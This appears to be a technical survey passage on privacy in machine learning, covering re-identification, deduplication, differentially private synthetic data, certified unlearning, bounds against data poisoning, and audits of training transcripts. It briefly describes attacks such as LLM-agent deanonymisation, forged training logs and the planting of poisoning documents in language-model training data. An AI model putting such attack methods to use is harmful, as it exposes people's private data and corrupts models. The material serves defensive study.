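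Even if every identifier is removed from a patient's record, the rest of the patient's story remains. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) split each record into separate facts and gave a simulated attacker three of them, reworded to resemble what an acquaintance might know. A search program used these facts to find the best match in the cleaned dataset, and a language model judged how much of the original record the match revealed. After Microsoft's commercial Azure tool removed the identifiers from a set of medical case descriptions, 74% of the information was still recoverable. The cases came from exam questions, and the three known facts came from the records themselves, so linking known facts to a patient's record may be harder in practice.

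The remaining clues can be ordinary words. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) lists pronouns, family terms and job titles, which reveal sex, relationships and occupation. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) adds geography and a patient's history over time, and notes that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups than for others.

Language models have also made it easier to combine such clues. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave a language-model agent internet access and pseudonymous posts from the forum Hacker News. The agent identified people with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

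*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives a more general reason why this repair can't guarantee privacy. Whether a sentence is private depends on its context. "She's feeling better now" can be harmless in one message but reveal an illness in another. Nobody can therefore specify exactly what a program should remove, so de-identification lowers the risk by an unknown amount.

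### Removing duplicates

Kandpal and colleagues found that repetition strongly affects memorisation. Models reproduced a passage about 1,000 times as often when it appeared 10 times in the training data as when it appeared once. If models reproduced passages in proportion to their frequency, the ratio would be 10.

They then compared two language models with 1.5 billion weights each. One was trained on ordinary web text, the other on the same text without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data and the second 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Earlier work had found that removing duplicates doesn't make a model worse at predicting text. But the best membership test still distinguished copied passages from new ones almost as well for the second model (0.87) as for the first (0.88).

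*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that near-copies, which a search for exact repeats misses, also contribute to memorisation. In The Pile, a widely used text collection, a tenth of the passages that occur 32 times have more than 32 additional near-copies.

A model can also leak text that appeared only once in its training data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses into fine-tuning text, each exactly once, and the models still reproduced some of them. Some addresses came out only after the model had trained on later, similar text. For example, John McCarthy's address might leak because the model later trained on text about other people called John. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases and repeated the relevant stage of training without the text that shared names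 with those addresses. The models then reproduced only 10 of the addresses.

### Removing the most exposed records

Since a few unusual records account for most of the privacy risk, an engineer might remove just those. Carlini and colleagues tested this on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained 200,000 small networks to measure how often LiRA succeeded on each photograph, removed the 5,000 most exposed, and trained new networks on the rest.

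On the 45,000 remaining photographs, the attack's hit rate rose from 0.1% against the original networks to 0.6% against the new ones, at the same false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Removing the most exposed records had exposed others. Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect.

They ruled out several other explanations. Two separate sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photographs, so measurement error was tiny. Removing 5,000 photographs at random barely changed the hit rate, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. The effect also persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicate images. The most likely explanation is that whether a photograph is unusual depends on what else is in the dataset. If a dataset has two photographs of ostriches and an engineer removes one, the network has to learn about ostriches from the other.

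Similarly, when Borkar and colleagues removed some people's email addresses from a language model's training data and retrained it, the new model reproduced other people's addresses that the old one hadn't. A privacy audit can therefore go out of date when anyone's data is removed from the training set, including at that person's request.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, removal still cut the overall hit rate from 1.5% to 0.6% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. This is a useful improvement, but it does not guarantee a limit on what another attack could find.

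### Replacing the records with synthetic ones

An engineer can instead discard every real record and train on invented ones with the same overall patterns. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call it a "common and dangerous misconception" that such synthetic data is automatically private. The model that generates the data learns from the real records and can memorise them. When Xin and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model to write synthetic medical cases, an attacker could still recover 48% of the information in the originals. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) showed that an attacker with only the synthetic text could often tell whether particular unusual texts had been planted in the real data.

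Differential privacy requires adding noise when the generator reads the real records. The lender in the reweighing example, for instance, has 100 files, from 40 accepted men, 20 rejected men, 10 accepted women and 30 rejected women. Adding or removing one person changes one of these counts by one. If the lender adds random noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale $1/\varepsilon$ to each count, the result is differentially private. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise is typically about 1, so the counts might become 41, 19, 9 and 32. The lender then generates that many made-up records of each kind.

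This works badly for tables with many columns. Thirty yes-or-no columns allow about a billion kinds of record, and noise would overwhelm the counts of the few that occur in the data. Practical methods measure noisy counts for a few columns at a time and build records that fit those counts.

For images and text, engineers usually fine-tune a generator by DP-SGD, the form of gradient descent that trained VaultGemma, and then let it write as many records as they need. If $g_i$ is the gradient from record $i$, each training step uses

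$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

Here $C$ is the cap on the length of each record's gradient, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the random noise.

Dividing by $b$ also shrinks the noise, so private training needs very large batches. For VaultGemma, $\sigma$ was about 0.61 and $b$ about 518,000. Across the model's billion weights, the noise in each step had a length of about 4% of $C$. With a batch of 500 and the same $\sigma$, the noise would have been about 39 times $C$, far larger than any possible signal.

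A method called Private Evolution avoids training altogether. It uses a public model to generate candidate records, matches each real record to the most similar candidate, and adds noise to the match counts. The model then generates variations of the candidates with the highest noisy counts.

### Why the guarantee carries over to the network

Let $M$ be a differentially private generator, so that $M(D)$ is the synthetic dataset it makes from the real data $D$. Let $D'$ be a neighbour of $D$, fix a training seed $s$, and take any set $O$ of possible networks. Write $A$ for the set of all synthetic datasets from which training with seed $s$ produces a network in $O$. Then

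$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(M(D), s) \in O] &= \Pr[M(D) \in A]\\
&\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta\\
&= e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(M(D'), s) \in O] + \delta.
\end{aligned}$$

The middle line applies the definition of differential privacy to the generator, and the other two follow from the definition of $A$. If the seed is random and independent of the data, averaging over seeds gives the same result. The argument doesn't depend on the network's size or the training method, so it covers every network trained only on the synthetic records.

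For this one property, then, repairing the data gives a proof without any inspection of the weights. How much the proof is worth depends on $\varepsilon$. Suppose an attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of $a$ when testing for Anna's record. Applying the definition to the event "the attacker says yes", and then to "the attacker says no" with the two datasets swapped, gives two limits on the hit rate $h$. Ignoring the tiny $\delta$,

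$$h \le e^{\varepsilon} a \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-a).$$

The smaller of the two is the cap:

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible hit rate at 1% false alarms | At 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.074% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate can do little better than guess. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the proof rules out almost nothing at that rate. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues say that practitioners consider values of $\varepsilon$ below 10 reasonable, though they consider only values below 1 strong.

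The argument for the larger values is that the caps hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, and real attackers usually know much less. LiRA's average hit rate against CIFAR-10 networks with no privacy protection was 1.5% at 0.01% false alarms, far below the 30% that $\varepsilon = 8$ permits. A generator with $\varepsilon = 8$ may therefore protect people well in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from testing.

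### When the guarantee fails

The proof holds only if training never uses the real records again. Suppose a hospital trains 20 networks on synthetic records and keeps the one that does best on real patients. That choice depends on the real patients' data, so the proof doesn't cover it. The same problem arises if engineers choose the generator's settings by trying several on the real data. They can make such choices privately and include them in the privacy calculation by adding the values of $\varepsilon$, so a generator with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a private selection step with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ give at most 1.5 in total. Alternatively, they can tune on the synthetic records. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) found that conclusions from tuning on synthetic images carried over to real ones.

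Anyone making a privacy claim also has to define what counts as one record. If $\varepsilon = 1$ protects each hospital visit and Anna has made 10 visits, the simple bound for Anna is $\varepsilon = 10$. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting everything from one user as a single unit where possible. Even then, several family members may mention one member's illness in messages from their own accounts.

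Duplicates weaken the guarantee in the same way. The guarantee in *VaultGemma* applies to each copy of a repeated sequence separately, so for a sequence that occurs seven times, the simple bound rises from $\varepsilon = 2$ to 14, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. Removing duplicates and identifiers before private training is still worthwhile. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) found that differential privacy greatly reduced leaks of personal details but didn't eliminate them, and recommended also removing such details from the data.

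Finally, the generator has to be implemented correctly, and the proof has to cover every step that uses the real data. Many generators start from a public language model that may already have been trained on the supposedly private records, and the privacy guarantee does not cover that earlier exposure. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of one medical dataset was in the public training text of the language model OLMo-2.

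Sun and colleagues also attacked synthetic text from generators with $\varepsilon$ as low as 0.5. At a few false-alarm rates, the measured hit rate was above the theoretical cap. They suggest one possible reason is that the starting model had already seen the data, but the cap should hold whatever that model had read. Chance, which they also mention, or a software bug seems more likely.

### What private records cost in accuracy

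Ordinary networks classify about 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists results for classifiers trained directly with DP-SGD, and *DPImageBench* (2025) gives results for classifiers trained on private synthetic images:

| Method | $\varepsilon = 1$ | Larger $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on the real images | 56.4% | 81.4% ($\varepsilon = 8$) |
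| Synthetic images, adapted Stable Diffusion | 65.2% | 69.9% ($\varepsilon = 10$) |
| Synthetic images, DP-GAN | 28.3% | 32.1% ($\varepsilon = 10$) |

The comparison isn't quite fair to DP-SGD, because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a vast number of public images. The 2023 diffusion study also used pre-training and reached 88.0%. On medical images, its classifiers scored 91.1%, against 96.5% for the best classifier trained on real images. Accuracy falls much more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, training on images from the adapted Stable Diffusion gave only 7.4% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 20.3% at $\varepsilon = 10$.

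For tables, researchers have refined methods based on noisy counts for two decades. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some of these statistical methods produce more useful data than machine-learning methods but run more slowly. The statistical methods can also miss patterns that involve many columns at once. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026) adapted Private Evolution to tables to capture such patterns. Its method improved classification accuracy by up to 10% over AIM, the best existing method tested, and ran 28 times faster.

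Text is where the losses are most striking. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, argue that earlier tests were too easy, because they asked for skills such as telling good film reviews from bad ones, which language models already have. They wrote about 200,000 training records about invented creatures and collected a similar number of recent news articles. Then they asked questions whose answers each appeared in about 200 records or more, so a model could learn them without relying on any one record. These are the scores of a model with four billion weights:

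| Training text | Invented creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no privacy guarantee | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, $\varepsilon = 100$ | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Even $\varepsilon = 100$, which guarantees practically no privacy, destroyed most of the knowledge. The private text still resembled the real creature records, scoring 0.73 on a similarity measure at $\varepsilon = 10$, compared with 0.83 without privacy. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cap on gradients caused the loss of knowledge, because unfamiliar names and numbers produce unusually large gradients, which the cap shrinks most. The generator would then learn the style of the records without the facts.

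They also asked the model about facts that appeared in only one record. It answered 0.9% of these questions correctly with no training, 2.1% after training on ordinary synthetic text and 0.8% after training on private synthetic text. The differences are small, but they suggest that ordinary synthetic text retains some details of individual records and that the private version blocks them.

Private synthetic text does better when the task is to sort documents into categories. On hospital discharge summaries, Sun and colleagues' classifier scored 76.3 out of 100 when trained on real records and 64.9 when trained on the best private synthetic text at $\varepsilon = 4$. Always choosing the most common answer scored 52.5. On sentences from cancer research, the score fell from 74.0 to 30.6. Much of that loss came from the generator rather than the noise, because even the best synthetic text without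 a privacy guarantee scored only 53.0.

### Private records or private training

DP-SGD can also train the final network directly on the real records. The same $\varepsilon$ then limits the same attacks on that network. Liu and colleagues tried this on their question sets, and the results were only slightly better than with private synthetic text. Most of the loss in performance therefore seems to come from private training, whether of the generator or the final network.

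VaultGemma is a larger-scale example of private training reducing a model's performance. It correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size answered 39.8% and the much older GPT-2 answered 6.0%. Its developers describe it as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma also produced a larger share of false facts than every ordinary Gemma model tested. However, VaultGemma passed a memorisation test in which every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some training text.

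Each new network that engineers train with DP-SGD on the same records uses up more of the privacy budget, but they can train any number of networks on one synthetic dataset without using any more of it. They can also read the synthetic records, label them and share them with other researchers. But a synthetic dataset has to preserve patterns for uses that nobody has thought of yet, which Ponomareva and colleagues consider harder in general than training one network privately. A hospital that needs only one classifier can therefore reasonably start with DP-SGD, while one that wants to share its data has more reason to create synthetic records.

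## Certifying what removing or altering data does to a trained network

Suppose a hospital trains a network on its patients' records without differential privacy, and Anna later asks it to delete hers. European data-protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", but erasing her file doesn't change the network's weights, which may still reveal her diagnosis. The hospital also has to unlearn her record, and Anna may want proof that it has done so.

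### Retraining, sharding and certified removal

The most reliable way to unlearn a record is to delete it and retrain the network from scratch. The new network is never trained on the record, so nobody can extract it. But each deletion request can then take as much computation as the original training run.

SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the amount of retraining. It splits the data into shards, trains a separate network on each, and combines their predictions. When somebody asks for a deletion, engineers retrain only the network whose shard held the record. With 20 equal shards, that takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining and removes the record's influence just as completely. The advantage shrinks if requests arrive together, because 20 requests for random records would affect about 13 of the 20 shards. Splitting the data may also make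 the model less accurate, as Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues point out in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025).

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, avoid retraining by calculating roughly where it would have ended up. Let $A$ be the training procedure, and let $M$ be a removal procedure that receives the trained model, the dataset $D$ and the record $z$ to remove. $M$ performs $\varepsilon$-certified removal if, for every dataset, every record and every set $O$ of possible models,

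$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[M(A(D), D, z) \in O]}{\Pr[A(D \setminus z) \in O]} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Unlike differential privacy, this definition compares a model that has unlearned the record with one trained without it. Full retraining satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$. Differentially private training satisfies it with no removal step, but usually lowers accuracy.

Guo and colleagues' removal procedure is a single Newton step,

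$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $w^*$ is the trained model, $\Delta$ is the gradient of the removed record's loss and $H$ is the Hessian for the remaining records. The correction $H^{-1}\Delta$ is the record's influence function. Take a model that predicts one number for everybody, trained with squared error on the values 2, 4 and 9. Its best prediction is their average, 5. To remove the 9, calculate $\Delta = 2(5-9) = -8$ and $H = 2 + 2 = 4$, which gives $w^- = 5 - 2 = 3$. That is exactly the average of 2 and 4.

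The step is exact for squared error, but for most other losses it leaves a small error that can still reveal that Anna's record was in the data. If she is the only patient with a rare diagnosis, a model that never saw her may give that diagnosis a weight of exactly zero. A weight of 0.001 would reveal that somebody with the diagnosis was in the data. Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training, so the hospital has to prepare before anyone asks for a deletion. Their bound on the error also grows with each removal, so the hospital eventually has to retrain anyway.

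The proof requires a convex loss, so it covers linear classifiers but not whole deep networks.

### Certificates for deep networks

Researchers have tried to extend the Newton step to deep networks, where the Hessian may have no usable inverse. In 2024, Binchi Zhang and colleagues addressed this by adding a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, according to *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues write in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) that the certificate still needs a smooth loss and a measure of the curvature at the best possible model.

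Other recent certificates also depend on convexity. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) allows the old and retrained models to be far apart, but requires a uniformly convex penalty on the weights. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the record being removed, but its full certificate for noisy training covers only ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) assumes convexity, as does all the earlier theory of certified unlearning it cites.

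Koloskova and colleagues' own method makes no assumption about the loss:

1. If the vector of weights is longer than a limit $C_0$, shrink it to that length.
2. Fine-tune the network on the remaining records, capping each gradient at length $C_1$ and adding random noise to every weight at every step.
3. After enough noisy steps to reach the chosen $\varepsilon$, continue with ordinary fine-tuning.

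To see why this works, imagine putting a second network, trained without Anna's record, through the same steps. After step 1 the two networks are at most $2C_0$ apart, and the noise blurs this gap until an observer can hardly tell them apart. For $T$ noisy steps of size $\gamma$, it is enough to give the noise on each weight a variance of

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\, T}\,(C_0 + C_1\gamma T)^2.$$

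Every weight receives noise, so the total noise grows with the size of the network. Koloskova and colleagues tested networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, making each unlearn a random tenth of its data at $\varepsilon = 1$. On CIFAR-10, the larger network reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, while retraining took 30.

It is doubtful that this saving comes from anything the old network had learned. One published run used $\sigma = 0.25$ and a version of the method that also shrinks the weights at every step. The noise in a single step had a length of about 35, while the weights had started at a length of at most 20. Each step halved the weights, so less than a billionth of the original ones remained after 30 steps. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then overtook retraining within about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues infer that the network had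 kept useful information, but the noisy weights may just have been a better starting point than the usual random ones.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a general reason for such doubts. The certificate covers any two starting points, including a network with random weights. If the procedure quickly turned the trained network into an accurate one, it would have to do nearly the same for the random network, which would make it a fast way to train from scratch. So an unlearning method with this kind of certificate can't guarantee good accuracy and also be much faster than the best retraining method.

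Dolgova and Stich avoid this problem by weakening the certificate. They replace the limit $C_0$ with an estimate of the distance between the two trained networks, and they add noise to one block of weights at a time. When they removed one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, their method took 0.85 minutes and reached 83.4% test accuracy, while retraining took 46 minutes and reached 86.1%. With the original method, a small vision transformer's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover.

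The new certificate holds only if the estimated distance is large enough, and Dolgova and Stich estimate it from ten pairs of training runs. Even if they used the largest of the ten distances, they could say with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of such pairs would be no farther apart than that. If a later measurement shows the estimate was too low, they can recalculate $\varepsilon$ without repeating the unlearning.

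Certificates are easier to obtain if most of the network was never trained on private data. Koloskova and colleagues froze a network trained on public images and trained only three new final layers on the private data. Unlearning then reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100 it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

Li and colleagues designed *PRUNE* to give a different kind of certificate, one that an outside auditor could check by querying the model. Comparison with a retrained network doesn't provide this, because a retrained network often gives the same answer on the deleted record as the original did. PRUNE therefore makes the network get that record wrong. It finds the region around Anna's record in which the network is linear, then attaches a patch that changes the answer there and is inactive elsewhere. The theorem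 guarantees a different prediction for her record and unchanged predictions for all other training records, though the second guarantee can fail if another record lies in the same region.

This certificate doesn't show that Anna's data no longer influences the network. The patch leaves the original weights intact, and anyone who obtains those weights can remove the patch. A conspicuously wrong answer on one patient's record may even suggest that she asked for its deletion. Li and colleagues report that PRUNE resists membership inference, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

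### From exact arithmetic to released weights

Certificates for unlearning usually assume exact arithmetic, but the hospital releases numbers that a computer has rounded. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that rounding can matter for these certificates, as it does for proofs about trained networks.

Errors build up when a service handles one deletion after another. Suppose it stores the total of its records' values, rounded to three significant figures. The total is 1,050, and the service deletes a record worth 4. The new total, 1,046, rounds back to 1,050. After ten such deletions the true total is 1,010, but the stored total is still 1,050. A model can fit the stored total perfectly and still be wrong about the remaining records.

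Zhao and colleagues' tool, ExecCert, tracks how far the stored numbers may have drifted. Before the service releases a model, ExecCert computes an upper bound on the distance between the model's weights and those that exact retraining would have produced. If the bound exceeds a preset limit, the service repairs the model or withholds it. In a stress test, a check against the stored numbers approved nearly all the models that had drifted too far, while ExecCert approved none of them. But ExecCert can be overcautious. The version that reuses earlier calculations at first certified only 4,838 of 7,293 acceptable models (66%). Recomputing the evidence for each model raised the share to 99.97%.

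The tool changed some decisions when Zhao and colleagues applied it to four published unlearning methods. With Guo and colleagues' method, the service sometimes had to retrain up to four requests earlier than under the original calculation. All 15 certificates from ScaleGUN, a method for data about networks of linked items, remained valid. CEU, another such method, did not meet the limit, with a typical error of 8.9% and a certified bound of 14.1%. The result can also depend on the file format. In one test, no weights saved in the 16-bit format BF16 could meet the limit, but weights saved in another 16-bit format could.

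ExecCert's reusable checks cover only a ridge-regression layer on top of a frozen network, so the tool can't check a deep network that has changed throughout. The largest example had 3,073 features from a language model with three billion weights.

### Bounding every network that training could produce

Closeness to a retrained model doesn't show whether a particular prediction would change. Abstract Gradient Training, the method developed by Sosnin and colleagues, addresses this directly. Let $\mathcal{T}(D)$ be the set of all datasets that a permitted change could produce from $D$, such as every dataset with up to 10 records missing. The aim is to prove that

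$$\mathrm{Train}(D', s) \models \varphi \quad \text{for all } D' \in \mathcal{T}(D).$$

A proof of this kind would supply what data repair usually lacks, which is a guarantee about a network before anyone has trained it. The method works as follows:

1. Fix the starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings.
2. For each record in a batch, use interval arithmetic to bound its gradient for all the weights that training could have reached so far. At the start, each weight has just one possible value.
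3. Bound the average gradient over all permitted changes to the batch. If up to $n$ of $b$ records may be missing, the highest possible average for any weight comes from dropping the $n$ smallest gradients, and the lowest from dropping the $n$ largest.
4. Use these bounds to update the range of each weight, and repeat for every batch.
5. For a new input, bound the network's output over the final ranges. If every network in them gives the same answer, the prediction is certified stable. If that answer is also right, it is certified correct.

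The example is again a model that predicts one number, $w$, for everybody. The records are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on a record $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$, so its gradient is $w - y$. Training starts at $w = 0$, and each step subtracts a tenth of the average gradient from $w$. With all five records, the first step takes $w$ to 0.4. If one record may be missing, the average gradient lies between −4.75 (without the 1) and −2.5 (without the 10), so $w$ lies between 0.25 and 0.475 after that step.

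After a second step on the same records, the method gives a range of 0.4525 to 0.925, while the true range is 0.475 to 0.9025. The bounds are valid but slightly too wide, because the calculation treats the old $w$ and the $w$ inside the gradient as if they could differ, and allows a different record to be missing at each step. These errors compound. After $t$ steps, the computed range has a width of $2.25(1.1^t - 1)$, while the true width is $2.25(1 - 0.9^t)$. At 50 steps, the computed width is about 262 and the true width is 2.24.

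Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because the method also lets different records be missing for different weights. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data. Wider or deeper networks gave weaker guarantees, and a higher learning rate made the bounds loosen faster. Calculating the bounds typically less than doubles the training time.

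An exact solver can track the dependencies that intervals leave out, but it is far slower. On a toy problem with 128 training points and 10 weights, Sosnin and colleagues bounded the effect of changing one label. Intervals gave the weights ranges with a total width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds, while the exact method reduced the total width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

### One calculation for poisoning, unlearning and privacy

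The choice of $\mathcal{T}(D)$ determines which changes to the data the procedure covers. For data poisoning, $\mathcal{T}(D)$ contains datasets in which an attacker has altered or replaced up to $n$ records. A replacement record could have a very large gradient, so training has to cap each entry of every gradient at $\kappa$. The $n$ replacements can then add at most $n\kappa$ to the sum in step 3.

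For unlearning, $\mathcal{T}(D)$ contains the datasets made by removing up to $n$ records from $D$. If a prediction is certified stable, retraining without Anna and up to $n-1$ other patients would give the same answer, so the hospital could keep using the old network for that prediction until it can retrain. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't unlearning in the usual sense. The old weights still depend on Anna's record, so the hospital shouldn't publish them.

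For privacy, the method reduces the noise needed to protect individual predictions. Suppose a network gives a yes-or-no answer. If the hospital assumes that one patient's record could always reverse the answer, it has to add noise with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$. But if the answer is certified stable when up to $n$ records are replaced, noise from a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with heavy tails) with scale

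$$\frac{6}{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon n/6}$$

is enough. At $\varepsilon = 2$ and $n = 15$, the scale falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. In three tests, predictions stayed almost as accurate as without noise at values of $\varepsilon$ up to ten times smaller than the standard approach needed. This protects the answers and not the weights, and each further answer uses up more of the privacy budget.

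These are some of the problems that Sosnin and colleagues tested with interval bounds:

| Data | Records in the dataset | What they trained with bounds | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | Networks with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and variants | 1 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | A linear classifier with 32 features | 3 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | The final layer of a small image network | 2 |
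| Driving video | 31,573 | The last few layers of a steering network | 2 |
| Film reviews | 40,000 | One hidden layer of 100 neurons on top of GPT-2 | 3 |

For the retinal scans, a network that had never been trained on one type of abnormality was fine-tuned on batches that included 3,000 scans of that type. Fine-tuning provably improved on the original network's accuracy as long as an attacker had mislabelled fewer than about 600 scans per batch. When the attacker could alter the images, changing about 500 scans by just over 0.02 was enough to remove this guarantee.

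On the digits, a rival method called DPA gave stronger guarantees against mislabelling in every comparison. DPA trained 3,000 networks on separate parts of the data and took a vote, so each bad label could affect only one vote. DPA needed about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

In principle, the property $\varphi$ could be a safety rule or individual fairness, and a verifier could check it for the whole range of final weights. The proof would then still hold after a deletion and retraining, provided that retraining used the same seed and kept the remaining records in the same order. However, Sosnin and colleagues certified only predictions and average errors, and the ranges would probably be too wide to prove a stricter property of a large network.

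### Checking which data somebody else used

A certificate does little for Anna if the hospital never ran the procedure, and no one can verify from the weights that it did. Thudi and colleagues found that different batches can produce almost the same training steps. In the one-number model the match can be exact, because the average gradient depends only on the average of the batch, so a batch of 2 and 6 moves $w$ exactly as far as a batch of 3 and 5. If Anna's value is 6, the hospital can keep its old weights and forge a training log that lists the batch of 3 and 5 in place of hers.

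Querying a model doesn't show whether data was removed, because a network actually retrained without the data may give the same answers as the old one. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, a 2024 paper by Binchi Zhang and colleagues, covers such checks.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose checking the training process instead. The developer gives an auditor a transcript containing the training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The auditor can then run three main tests.

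One way to check a training run is to rerun a few stretches of it and see whether each leads from one checkpoint to the next, allowing for small differences between computers. Rerunning all of it would take too much computation.

A cheaper test uses a temporary effect of training. A network does unusually well on the data it has just seen, and this advantage then fades. For a record $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the auditor computes

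$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = (\text{average loss on unseen data}) - (\text{loss on } d).$$

If the transcript is accurate, this number should jump at the checkpoint immediately after the network trained on $d$. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in two language models with 70 million and a billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger of the two. The auditor needs only a small sample of records from each stretch of training, and can also estimate what share of the claimed data the developer skipped.

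Finally, the auditor checks that the starting weights and data order came from a random seed the developer committed to in advance. This stops the developer from choosing convenient starting weights, or from rearranging records until a false dataset appears to produce the real network. It also blocks the known methods of forging a log.

Together, the tests caught all the published attacks on earlier schemes of this kind, and they can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used for training. Choi and colleagues don't claim a proof, and a new attack might succeed. The auditor also has to see the data and the weights, so a hospital that wanted to show it had deleted Anna's record would have to reveal everyone else's to the auditor.

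The tests are also least useful for a single deletion. Choi and colleagues say that an efficient auditor will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few records. An auditor who samples 1% of the records has a 1% chance of including any particular one. This matters for safety too, because an auditor sampling a huge collection could easily overlook the few planted documents needed to poison a language model.

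## Whether repairing one property helps or harms the others

Most repairs target one property, and researchers often measure only that property and accuracy. A hospital could therefore prove that it had removed Anna's record and still not know whether its new network was less fair or easier to fool.

### Sixteen repair methods compared

You and colleagues measured more than that in their comparison of 16 repair methods. They used five image classifiers, from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to a 249-layer network for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. All 16 methods aim to correct wrong answers. Besides accuracy and the share of errors repaired, You and colleagues measured three possible side effects:

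- Robustness: how often an attack that slightly changes an image succeeds.
- Fairness: the average gap between two groups in true-positive and false-positive rates.
- Regressions: the share of test images that the original network got right and the repaired one gets wrong.

| What the method changes | Errors repaired | Relative change in accuracy | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
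| Single layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Single neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

The regressions explain why accuracy barely moved. A network with 86% accuracy gets 14% of images wrong, so repairing 14.82% of its errors fixes about 2% of all images. Breaking another 1.94% almost cancels the gain. Methods repaired more than 5% of the errors without losing accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases, and in 10 of those the method changed the whole model.

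Four of the methods work through the training data. FSGMix and DeepRepair generate altered images that resemble a network's failures, HUDD selects images similar to them, and HybridRepair labels new images where the existing data is sparse. These are their side effects on the four smaller datasets, where a plus sign means an improvement:

| | Robustness | Fairness, faces | Fairness, CIFAR-10S | Regressions |
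|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGMix | −0.9% to +1.1% | −14.0% | −0.4% | 0.01% to 0.49% |
| DeepRepair | −3.4% to +3.8% | +13.7% | 0.0% | 0.07% to 0.73% |
| HUDD | −8.7% to −4.1% | +23.8% | −7.0% | 0.33% to 6.59% |
| HybridRepair | −2.0% to +0.3% | +3.5% | +2.0% | 0.52% to 1.35% |

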